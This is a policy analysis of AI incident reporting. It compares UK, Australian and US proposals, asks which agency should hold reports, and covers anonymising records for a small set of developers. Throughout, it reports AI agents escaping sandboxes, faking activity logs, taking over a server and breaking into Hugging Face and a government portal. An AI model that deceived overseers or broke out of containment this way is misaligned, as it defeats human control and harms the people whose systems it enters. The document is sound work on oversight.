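Neither the United Kingdom nor Australia has a general law requiring AI developers to report incidents. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and regulators for fields such as medicine and finance. Researchers and a parliamentary committee want the UK to add a duty to report. Australia's government has promised a reporting law.

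### What a government without a reporting duty misses

A safety institute learns how a model behaves by testing it with whatever access the developer has agreed to give, and a sector regulator learns about failures in its sector. Neither is well placed to see a fault that affects several sectors or one that appears inside a company before release.

Suppose an update makes a general-purpose model invent details when it summarises long files. A hospital gets a false patient history, a bank gets a false credit record, and a local council wrongly stops someone's benefits. The medical regulator might hear about the first case and the financial regulator about the second, but each would see only an isolated mistake. Perhaps only the developer would realise that its update caused all three, and it would have no general duty to tell the government.

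Tommy Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, described this problem in June 2024 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He expected some regulators to collect some reports but to miss the new kinds of harm that the most advanced models might cause. The paper names four kinds of incident that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then responsible for AI policy, would struggle to see:

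- failures of highly capable general-purpose models, such as discrimination or agents that act against their developers' intentions;
- failures of AI that the government itself uses in public services;
- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or attempts to develop biological weapons;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves.

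The paper counts more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* traces this figure to the OECD's database and gives three recent examples: a government algorithm that wrongly flagged some 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud, a faked video of Keir Starmer abusing his staff, and Network Rail's use of facial recognition on passengers. The first is a malfunction, the second is misuse, and in the third the software may have worked as intended. The total therefore shows that journalists report many incidents, but it is a poor measure of how often or how badly AI systems fail.

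### Starting with the government's own AI

Shaffer Shane recommended three steps. The first was a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI. The government could do this by expanding the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The reports would go to a government body, which might also share them with the public.

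He called this step "low-hanging fruit". Ministers don't need a new law to tell their own departments to report, and the people affected often have no choice about using the service. A benefits claimant can't switch to another benefits office the way a customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can switch to another shop.

In the example of the faulty update, the government could learn of the council's mistake this way if the scheme included local authorities. But the council might be unable to explain the mistake, because its supplier would hold the model's logs. To get useful reports, a department would need contracts that require suppliers to keep those logs and hand them over.

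The second step was to ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps were. The third was to give the science and technology department the staff to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The database would start by covering the most urgent gap and could eventually take in every report that UK regulators receive. It would then be a clearinghouse, and its staff could connect the hospital's report with the bank's if both named the underlying model.

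According to the paper, such a hub would show regulators how AI was failing in practice, coordinate the response to major incidents, and pass early warnings to AISI and the government's own risk assessors. Coordinating a response requires people who can act within hours, while finding patterns may require months of reports. A pilot with a handful of staff would probably have to choose between coordinating responses and looking for patterns.

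Ekaterina Almasque, an investor at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Computing that the proposal made sense because investors want a stable set of rules. But she doubted the comparison with aviation and medicine. She argued that AI will spread into every sector, so nobody can track each incident, and that trying to do so could create too much red tape for companies. This is a good argument against requiring every business to report every wrong answer from a chatbot, but a weaker one against the paper's plan, which starts with public bodies and then moves to whichever gap experts consider most urgent.

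The hub would now need to be based in a different department. Responsibility for AI policy is split between the Cabinet Office and a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the minister for AI works in both.

### Powers to demand information in an emergency

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience returned to the subject on 25 September 2025 with a report on AI emergencies, such as an attack that uses AI to shut down critical infrastructure. Whittaker summarised the report for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The Centre found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and relied on voluntary commitments that were "imperfect and fragile".

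The Centre wanted the AI bill then expected from the government to require companies to report serious incidents. It also wanted the bill to let ministers demand information from AI companies during a crisis, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. The Centre modelled this plan on the UK's approach to biological threats and cited the COVID-19 pandemic as a reason to prepare for unlikely disasters.

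A power to demand information is useful only once officials know there is something to ask about. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, a minister with this power could have ordered every large developer covered by the law to search its logs for the attack. OpenAI might then have found its agents' traces before its own alert on 19 July. But no outsider had reason to ask in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw an agent reach the internet.

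A duty to report would have to cover that earlier period. Whether the Centre's version would do so depends on what counts as a serious incident, since nobody outside OpenAI had yet noticed any harm. Ministers would also need to decide when a crisis begins. If they had to declare a crisis before using the emergency powers, a puzzling breach at a single company might not qualify.

### How the Commons committee took up the question

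The Hugging Face breach led two committees of the House of Commons to press the government. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

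The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, wrote to the minister on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The reply did not mention incident reports.

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee said it might ask the companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, and gave four examples of such incidents. The table shows how California's law would apply to an event of each kind.

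| Example the committee gave | An event of this kind | Must a developer report it in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | OpenAI's agents fake parts of their activity logs | Debatable |
| Safeguards being circumvented | OpenAI's agents get onto the internet in May | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| Unauthorised replication | An agent copies its own model to an outside server (invented) | Probably not, unless someone is hurt |
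| Evidence that human control may be failing | OpenAI's agents take over one of its internal servers in July | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |

All four examples describe what a model does and none requires an injury, so a UK law built on them could cover many events that most definitions treat as near misses. But the committee offered them as a question for companies. A law would need tighter wording, because a user who tricks a chatbot into swearing has also circumvented its safeguards.

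The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels for the hearing on 13 October. The first included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards. The four companies came next, followed by AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior officials. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and the committee put their evidence to the companies immediately afterwards. This let MPs compare accounts of the same firms, though former employees cannot know what a company has changed since they left.

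### What *Guardrails for growth* found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, and recommends ways to close each one. The committee praises AISI's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, let AISI see a new model before release, or act when AISI disagrees with it about a model's safety.

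The committee was concerned partly because agents had that year broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. It also cited a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about hostile actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attacks and biological weapons. The breakouts are the stronger evidence for a reporting duty, because a developer can see its own agents misbehave but may never learn that a terrorist has downloaded its model.

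Several of the other gaps would limit what a reporting duty could achieve. The UK has no legal right of access to models and no independent verification of companies' safety claims, so officials would have trouble checking the reports they received. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection, so an engineer who knew that an agent had been out of control for nine hours would take a risk by contradicting an employer that told the government its staff had intervened promptly. The government also lacks powers to restrict or halt the use of a model, so even after a full and honest report, officials might only be able to ask the company to act.

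Closing only the reporting gap would still help, because the government could warn others, but it would rely on the company's account of the incident.

Parliament would also have to contend with firms in the United States and China, which develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction. A law could cover any company that offers a model to British customers and punish violations with fines or exclusion from the UK market. This might work for OpenAI, which has UK customers to lose, but it would work less well for the developer of an open-weight model, because people can keep using copies they have already downloaded. A company might also argue, as it could under the EU's AI Act, that the law does not cover a model it has never released.

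### The British government's position

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. The second is transparency, which he said means developers must share what they know about risks and "report incidents rapidly". The third is independent verification, possibly by experts working inside AI companies. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* and thought the principles echoed his committee's report.

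The proposals are a long way from becoming law. Burnham called them the start of a conversation about global guardrails, which he wants to pursue when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He said he had spoken directly to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought governments needed to intervene.

Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Attacks may have increased, or victims may have become better at recognising when AI was involved. Either way, the government could see a change within weeks because organisations had a place to report attacks. It has no comparable figure for agents that escape from their developers' control.

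A cybersecurity law might provide part of an AI incident reporting system. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to compare the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the evidence it heard on companies' safety testing and incident reporting. Cybersecurity laws usually place duties on organisations whose systems are attacked. In a case like the July breach, such a duty would be more likely to make Hugging Face file a report than OpenAI, and it would probably not lead to any report about the escape in May.

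### Australia's proposed standards

In Australia, the idea of a reporting duty appeared in a consultation about data centres. In September 2026, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published *Getting it right*, which sought views on national standards for large data centres and for companies that train AI models in the country. Much of it concerns energy, water and local communities, but its conditions for AI training also cover security and safety. On 18 September, ABC News reported that companies could have to report "rogue AI" incidents. Its journalist, writing as cmwlsn, was pleasantly surprised that the proposals included any safety rules for frontier models (*AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026).

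A condition on training gives the government influence over companies that want to build or rent a large data centre in Australia, but none over companies that train their models elsewhere. Those companies' agents could still break into Australian websites from abroad.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but the public did not learn of this until September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry sent early advice to the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October. The inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them.

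An expert inside the company could report an incident that managers had dismissed or preferred to keep quiet, but Australia would have to persuade or compel foreign companies to let the expert in.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. OpenAI had also added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. Kwon's support is useful to the government, but a breach of a government portal is the easiest case. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of an escape that its staff stopped before the agent reached anyone else's system.

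On 10 November the Australian government confirmed that it would put mandatory safety and security rules into law. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, the rules would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia, which sounds broader than companies training models there. A new regulator would enforce the rules and could impose significant penalties. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists rapid incident reporting and independent evaluation of models among the duties. Mills expects the legislation in early 2027, and the government has yet to specify the civil penalties.

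In the Medicare case, OpenAI took a month to notify the government and did so through a general public inbox. A regulator with a duty to receive reports would fix the problem of where to send them. The bill's deadline, and the event that starts it, will also affect how quickly companies report.

The day after the announcement, news outlets reported that the government might also make it a crime for an AI company not to take reasonable steps to stop its models from doing harm. Dynamic Business reports that Australia would be the first country to pass such a law. The offence would give companies a strong reason to contain their agents, but it could also make their lawyers wary of candid reports, which prosecutors might use as evidence. Parliament could reduce the legal risk of candid reporting by counting a prompt and complete report as one of the reasonable steps.

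## Which government body should hold the data

Proposals for a government record of AI incidents often make one agency responsible for receiving reports, investigating serious events, enforcing the law and publishing lessons. Each of these jobs needs different powers, and different bodies can do them, as several did after the breach of Hugging Face.

| Function | What it takes | Who did it after the Hugging Face breach |
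|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | A secure channel and staff who understand the reports | The EU's AI Office, and the law enforcement agency that Hugging Face told |
| Investigating | Access to logs, documents and witnesses | METR and Redwood Research, with OpenAI's consent; later, federal and state officials |
| Enforcing | Power to fine, sue or order changes | California, which sued OpenAI in November |
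| Publishing lessons | Freedom to share findings with people who can use them | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the two outside reviewers |

California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Lawsuits pass on lessons slowly, however, because lawyers collect what they need to win and a settlement can keep much of it private. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that officials who investigate only the model's behaviour, and not managers' decisions or the design of the test environment, may end up helping the company defend itself.

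Some proposals give one body both the incident data and the power to regulate companies. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) would have a single Indian agency keep the record of AI incidents in telecoms, write the reporting rules and penalize companies that break them. The EU comes close to this arrangement. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Office and the market surveillance authorities, which receive the reports, also do almost all the supervision and enforcement. Providers of AI systems investigate their own incidents and have no specific duty to report the results.

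### What a receiving body needs

Six criteria matter most for the body that receives and keeps reports:

- technical skill, because someone has to read an agent's logs and judge whether the company's explanation fits them;
- legal power to demand missing records;
- secure storage, because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet;
- independence, so that neither companies nor politicians can change or bury a finding;
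- the trust of reporters, because an engineer who fears exposure will keep quiet;
- reach across sectors, because one faulty model can cause trouble in several of them.

Ezell and colleagues also want governments to build secure reporting systems and the technical capacity to investigate causes. Governments can buy both, but combining legal power with trust is harder, and much of the disagreement over which body should hold the data is about whether to give up legal power or trust.

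### Agencies that already exist

Croxton and colleagues favour NIST, which cannot fine anyone, so companies have less to fear from it. NIST also houses the government's main team of AI testers, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it.

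The center is also small. In August, CNN reported that it had roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million in annual funding. By Croxton and colleagues' estimate, a voluntary hub alone could cost as much as all of the center's current work.

A cybersecurity agency has more experience handling urgent reports and dangerous details. CISA, which would have shared the job with NIST under the Warner–Tillis bill, would recognise most of what happened at Hugging Face, because it looked like an ordinary intrusion. CISA would be less able to help with a report about a hiring program that rejects disabled applicants.

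Defense and intelligence bodies have the most secure storage, and a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, is already building the federal reporting system. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for treating incidents as security threats, but its argument does not depend on an intelligence agency receiving the reports. A developer would write a "national security case" for a model before releasing it, then report any event that weakened a claim in that document. A government agency would contain the incident and strengthen defenses.

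This definition could cover near misses. If a developer's safety case relied on its sandbox, an escape like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May would be reportable even if it harmed nobody. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model involved, so it might not have written a safety case that the escape could weaken.

The main drawback of having an intelligence agency hold the data is secrecy. CNN reported that some officials wanted the NSA to handle model testing, while others thought its rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. Those rules could be a bigger problem for incident reports, since the people who most need a warning may be engineers without security clearances at a small software company.

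Sector regulators know their industries and can often demand records. The Indian proposal relies on this expertise, since a telecoms body would know which network failures matter. But if a general-purpose model were faulty, each regulator would see only the incidents in its own sector. Sector regulators would therefore do better to contribute to a shared record than to run it.

### New regulators, investigation boards and private verifiers

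A new AI regulator could cover every sector and have the power to demand logs from the start. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build high-risk or sophisticated general-purpose models, according to *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Senator Warner's July 2026 bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but Office of Senator Warner (2026) places it in a section on testing models before release, which is a different job from keeping incident reports.

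Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would use the Commerce Department instead. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The department would decide which models are covered. But Commerce's main mission is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with publicising failures. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISSI from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State for this reason.

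Other advocates care most about investigation. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* sets out what Dixon and Frase's investigation board would do: find root causes, advise developers and policymakers, and educate the public. Mackenzie Arnold, director of US policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that mandatory reporting must come with the ability to investigate. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) covers the call by Arnold and others for a federal agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The agency could compel documents and testimony. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes an Aspen Institute framework for states to investigate AI incidents.

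Wei and Heim attribute the NTSB's success partly to its lack of regulatory authority, partly to its insulation from politics, and partly to its letting outside experts and affected parties take part in investigations. Companies take part because they want to see the evidence, and an AI board could offer developers the same incentive. The board would study only a few events in depth, so it would be a poor place to send every report, but it should be able to read all the reports when choosing which events to study.

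A government can also pay another organization to receive reports, as the FAA does with NASA, or rely on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill under which licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to the federal AI center at least twice a year. A state or federal attorney general could go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares this to an independent crash test.

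This plan separates the people who examine a model from the officials who punish its maker. But two reports a year would be far too slow if an agent escaped, so verifiers would also have to be required to report incidents immediately. If developers could choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier might hesitate to upset a client.

### The offices California and New York chose

Neither state gave its reports to a body with an established record in AI. The states do not appear to have explained their choices publicly, but practical reasons are easy to guess.

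California's Office of Emergency Services has experience with disasters, so it can act quickly on a report that lives are in danger. It is less clearly suited to judging whether faked activity logs show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises companies that closely guard their secrets, but its AI office made its first full-time hire only in September. Both states still need people who can analyse a model's behaviour.

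Both also leave lawsuits to the state attorney general. This separates the office that receives reports from the one that enforces the law, but the separation is limited in California because the attorney general there can also pass incident reports to other parts of government. A developer's lawyers would probably write each report assuming that a prosecutor will read it.

### Whether the receiving body should be able to punish

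The argument against giving the receiving body any power to punish has three premises:

1. Often only a developer and its staff know about a near miss.
2. They can usually keep quiet without anyone finding out.
3. The prospect of a fine makes them more likely to keep quiet, or to leave out embarrassing details.

The escape in May supports the first premise. The second is weaker, because independent researchers exposed the attack on RubyGems and an employee can always disclose an incident. The third fits aviation, but most US railroads stayed out of NASA's similar programme, so companies may not report even to a body that poses no threat to them. AI companies would still have reason to fear lawsuits and competitors.

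Wei and Heim note that a regulator may not look hard for incidents that would reflect badly on its own work. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them unless their roles are kept separate. It argues that aviation avoids both problems by separating airlines, regulators and crash investigators. It cites Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigation authorities.

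People who want a receiving body with stronger powers start from different premises:

1. The company with the most to hide is the least likely to volunteer a full account.
2. A body that cannot demand records has to rely on that account.
3. Companies can ignore advice when nothing happens to those who do.

Events since July support the first two. Senator Josh Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at a September hearing of the Senate subcommittee Hawley chairs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The EU's AI Office had to follow up OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures with formal requests. After serving an investigative subpoena, California alleged 80 losses of control, far more than the handful of episodes in the news. The allegation is unproven, and the state may be counting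 minor escapes, but it suggests that voluntary accounts can omit a lot.

The third premise is weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, yet Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in published documents about their models, credited it with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The institute has almost six times the center's funding and better connections within its own government, which may matter more than the power to fine.

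Separating the power to demand evidence from the power to punish would resolve much of the dispute. The body that receives reports could have a legal right to a developer's logs but no power to fine the developer for what it finds in them. A regulator would punish companies that failed to report. The receiving body would tell the regulator when a report was late or missing, but would not hand over reports from companies that had complied. Enforcement agencies could still get summaries, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists as one way to share information from reports.

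Under this arrangement, a state attorney general might spend months after a serious breach looking for facts that another agency already had. Legislators could exclude deaths and suspected crimes from the protection, as aviation does, and accept the delay for near misses, which enforcers would seldom hear about without the protection.

### The independence of the federal AI center

CAISSI has the technical skill to receive US reports, but the White House has repeatedly intervened in its work. In April it removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In June officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House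 Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

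On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

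The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure that the US continued to lead in the technology.

AP's account is evidence that the staff's supervision changed, but not that anyone rewrote a finding. The pause in June is more troubling for a clearinghouse, because it stopped the center from publishing its assessments. Together, the change in supervision and the pause show that the center's independence depends on the president's goodwill. The center's responsibilities are not written into law, so the administration can change its leaders, its supervisors and what it publishes without asking Congress.

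The same administration used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A developer could reasonably worry that a candid report to the center about a near miss would reach the people who decide whether it can sell its next model.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the center's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not by itself keep incident reports away from the White House. Congress would also have to specify who may read a report that identifies a company, limit the grounds for dismissing the director, and require the center to publish its findings on a fixed schedule.

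## Public access and anonymity when there are few developers

The law has to settle who may read the reports besides the agency that keeps them. Secrecy about an AI incident can protect the person who reported it, the company whose system was involved, or the people harmed. Each needs different details kept secret, so a single rule for the whole report will usually hide too much or too little.

### Whom secrecy protects

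An engineer who reports her employer needs the clearinghouse to keep her name from the company. The clearinghouse can still publish the company's name, unless her team is so small that the published account would identify her. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, fear of being identified is a main reason individuals don't report, and it persists even in anonymous systems.

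A company may want to protect its trade secrets, its reputation, or both. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as a method of training a model. The fact that a company's agent broke into a hospital's server is embarrassing but not a trade secret. Companies have a reason to treat embarrassing facts as trade secrets when they decide what to black out.

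People harmed by an AI system may need privacy too. A patient's conversation with a chatbot can reveal an illness. The receiving body can usually protect the patient by removing names and exact dates, without hiding who made the chatbot. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that pseudonyms and aggregation may fail to protect users whose data end up in monitoring logs. Some victims want publicity, as Hugging Face did when it announced its own breach. Wei and Heim cite research showing that manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public, so an agreement that appears to protect both sides may mostly benefit the company.

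### Levels of access

A receiving body can prepare several versions of the same record for different readers. The table shows what each version might contain for the Hugging Face breach.

| Level of access | Who can read it | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full public record | Anyone | OpenAI's name, the dates, the sequence of events and the cause |
| Public summary | Anyone | Agents at one developer escaped from a test and broke into another company |
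| Vetted researchers | People the receiving body has approved, under a confidentiality agreement | Transcripts of the agents' reasoning, without personal data |
| Regulators only | The receiving body and any agencies the law names | Staff names, business secrets and complete logs |

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on AI agents should contain. They suggest different versions of a report for public release, for reproducing an incident and for use in court. They also distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose. Otherwise, someone could attack a company to force it to reveal its secrets in a report.

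Access for vetted researchers is useful when a summary has too little detail to learn from and the full record is too sensitive to publish. METR and Redwood Research had similar access in August, but OpenAI set the limits of their review. A body that receives incident reports could set those limits itself. It would have to check applicants for conflicts of interest, which may be common in a field where many experts have worked for a developer.

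### Why removing names is not enough

NASA can protect a pilot who reports an incident by deleting her name and her airline's, because thousands of other pilots could have written the same report. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Outsiders know a lot about each one's products, partners and release dates, so they may be able to tell which company a report describes even when its name has been removed.

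Computer scientists measure this kind of protection with k-anonymity. A record is k-anonymous if it could have come from at least k sources, so a higher k means better protection.

Suppose six developers, A to F, must report incidents, and A reports that an agent escaped from its sandbox during a test of hacking skills. All six run such tests, so if the receiving body publishes only what A reported, the record could describe any of them, and k is six. To make the record more useful, its staff add that the test took place at an outside laboratory and that the developer paused training for a week afterwards. Anyone who follows the industry can check which developers match both details.

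| Developer | Uses an outside laboratory | Paused training that month | Fits the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | No |
| F | No | No | No |

Either detail alone would leave three candidates, but together they leave only A and B, so k is two. Under a rule requiring at least three candidates, staff who checked each detail separately would have approved both.

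A journalist who knows nothing else has an even chance of guessing that the developer was A. But B knows that it did not file the report, so B can be certain that A did. When k developers fit a description, any of them that did not file the report has only k − 1 candidates to consider. If several of these developers share what they know, each additional one rules out another candidate. Even the original sentence, which fits all six developers, would identify A if the other five publicly denied involvement.

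The measure also doesn't account for how likely each candidate is. If A runs nine times as many tests as B, k is still two, but a reader might reasonably put the chance that it was A at 90%.

### What each safeguard costs

The receiving body can make developers harder to identify by publishing less, publishing later, or combining more cases. Each method also makes the published information less useful to other developers.

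Coarse categories replace a description with a broad label, such as "loss of control during testing". Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. They acknowledge that broad categories can hide important differences. An agent that deletes the wrong file and one that breaks into a hospital could both fall under "loss of control during testing", and a developer who read only the label would not know what to fix.

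Small-cell suppression means withholding any number below a set minimum. Suppose an agency hides counts below five, and a year's reports include five cases of deception and two of loss of control. If the agency publishes the deception count and the total of seven, readers can find the hidden count by subtraction, so it must also hide the total. The public then learns nothing about loss of control, although developers may most need to hear about a rare kind of incident.

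A dishonest reporter can also get around the minimum. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file crafted reports and combine them with the published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. For example, if a rival filed four false reports of loss of control and the agency then published a count of five, the rival would know there had been one real case. Checking reports before counting them would prevent this, but it would take staff time.

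Delayed release allows public interest to fade and may give the company time to fix the problem before publication. It does little to stop competitors from working out the source, since they can still remember events from a year earlier. It also delays the warning to other developers. If a body that receives reports had learned in late May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, and had waited a year to publish, other developers would not have heard about it until ten months after the Hugging Face breach.

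Multi-year aggregation combines small annual counts into larger totals. Two incidents a year become six over three years, which passes a minimum of five. But the total doesn't show whether there were two incidents each year or all six were in the third. Developers may also have retired most of the models involved by the time the total appears.

### California's anonymized summaries

California's Office of Emergency Services will soon face these choices when it writes its anonymized annual reports. According to CalMatters, the public will not learn which models were involved in the incidents. The incident reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, so the annual reports may be all the public sees.

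The group of possible sources is very small. If the only frontier developers are still the two publicly known in January 2026, any record would reveal its source to the other company. The office has also made sources easier to guess by telling legislators that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents. If the first annual report mentions a single case of deception, many readers will suspect one of those two.

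Stricter anonymity could leave the annual report almost empty. There are four categories of critical safety incident and perhaps a few cases a year, so a rule that withholds any count below five might remove every number. Companies' own publications would not fill the gap. CalMatters reported that a Stanford group found only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly report incidents. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the group, was also a lead author of the report behind California's law.

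The office could protect a developer's anonymity by publishing the lesson from an incident without describing the incident itself. For example, it could advise developers to check whether agents under test can leave messages for one another, without saying whether this had happened, when, or how often. Readers could not be sure that the advice came from an incident, but developers would also have no way to judge how urgent it was.

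### How the road safety regulator publishes crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) names companies and limits what they can keep secret. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required certain carmakers and operators to report crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or assisting the driver, or within 30 seconds of its use. They have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or hits a pedestrian or cyclist. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA counts 106 companies under the order and expects about 9,574 filings a year, including updates.

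Anyone can download the data, which NHTSA updates monthly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency protects individuals by deleting personal information, the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash. Companies can claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA withholds these items until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

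Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculated that Tesla filed about 85% of all reports on driver assistance systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and used the option to redact the narrative in 99.9% of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs.

Lambert then identified some of the crashes anyway by comparing the city, month, vehicle, road, speed and time still given in the public files with local news and police accounts. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, but Tesla had redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that an investigation had identified three more fatal crashes by November.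 The redactions therefore hid from the public why the cars had stopped without preventing the crashes from being identified.

Tesla argues that publishing the details would help its competitors. When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the data, Tesla told the court that rivals could use it to judge how well each version of its software worked, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. According to The Drive's summary of the argument, rivals would also learn cheaply what Tesla had paid a lot to find out. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA about eight crashes, Tesla added that its submission revealed how it investigates incidents.

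*Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the court found the narratives and version data confidential because disclosure would cause competitive harm, but found that NHTSA had not shown this for the data on driving conditions. An AI law that lets companies claim confidentiality for narratives could produce the same result, even if legislators intended the exception to be narrow.

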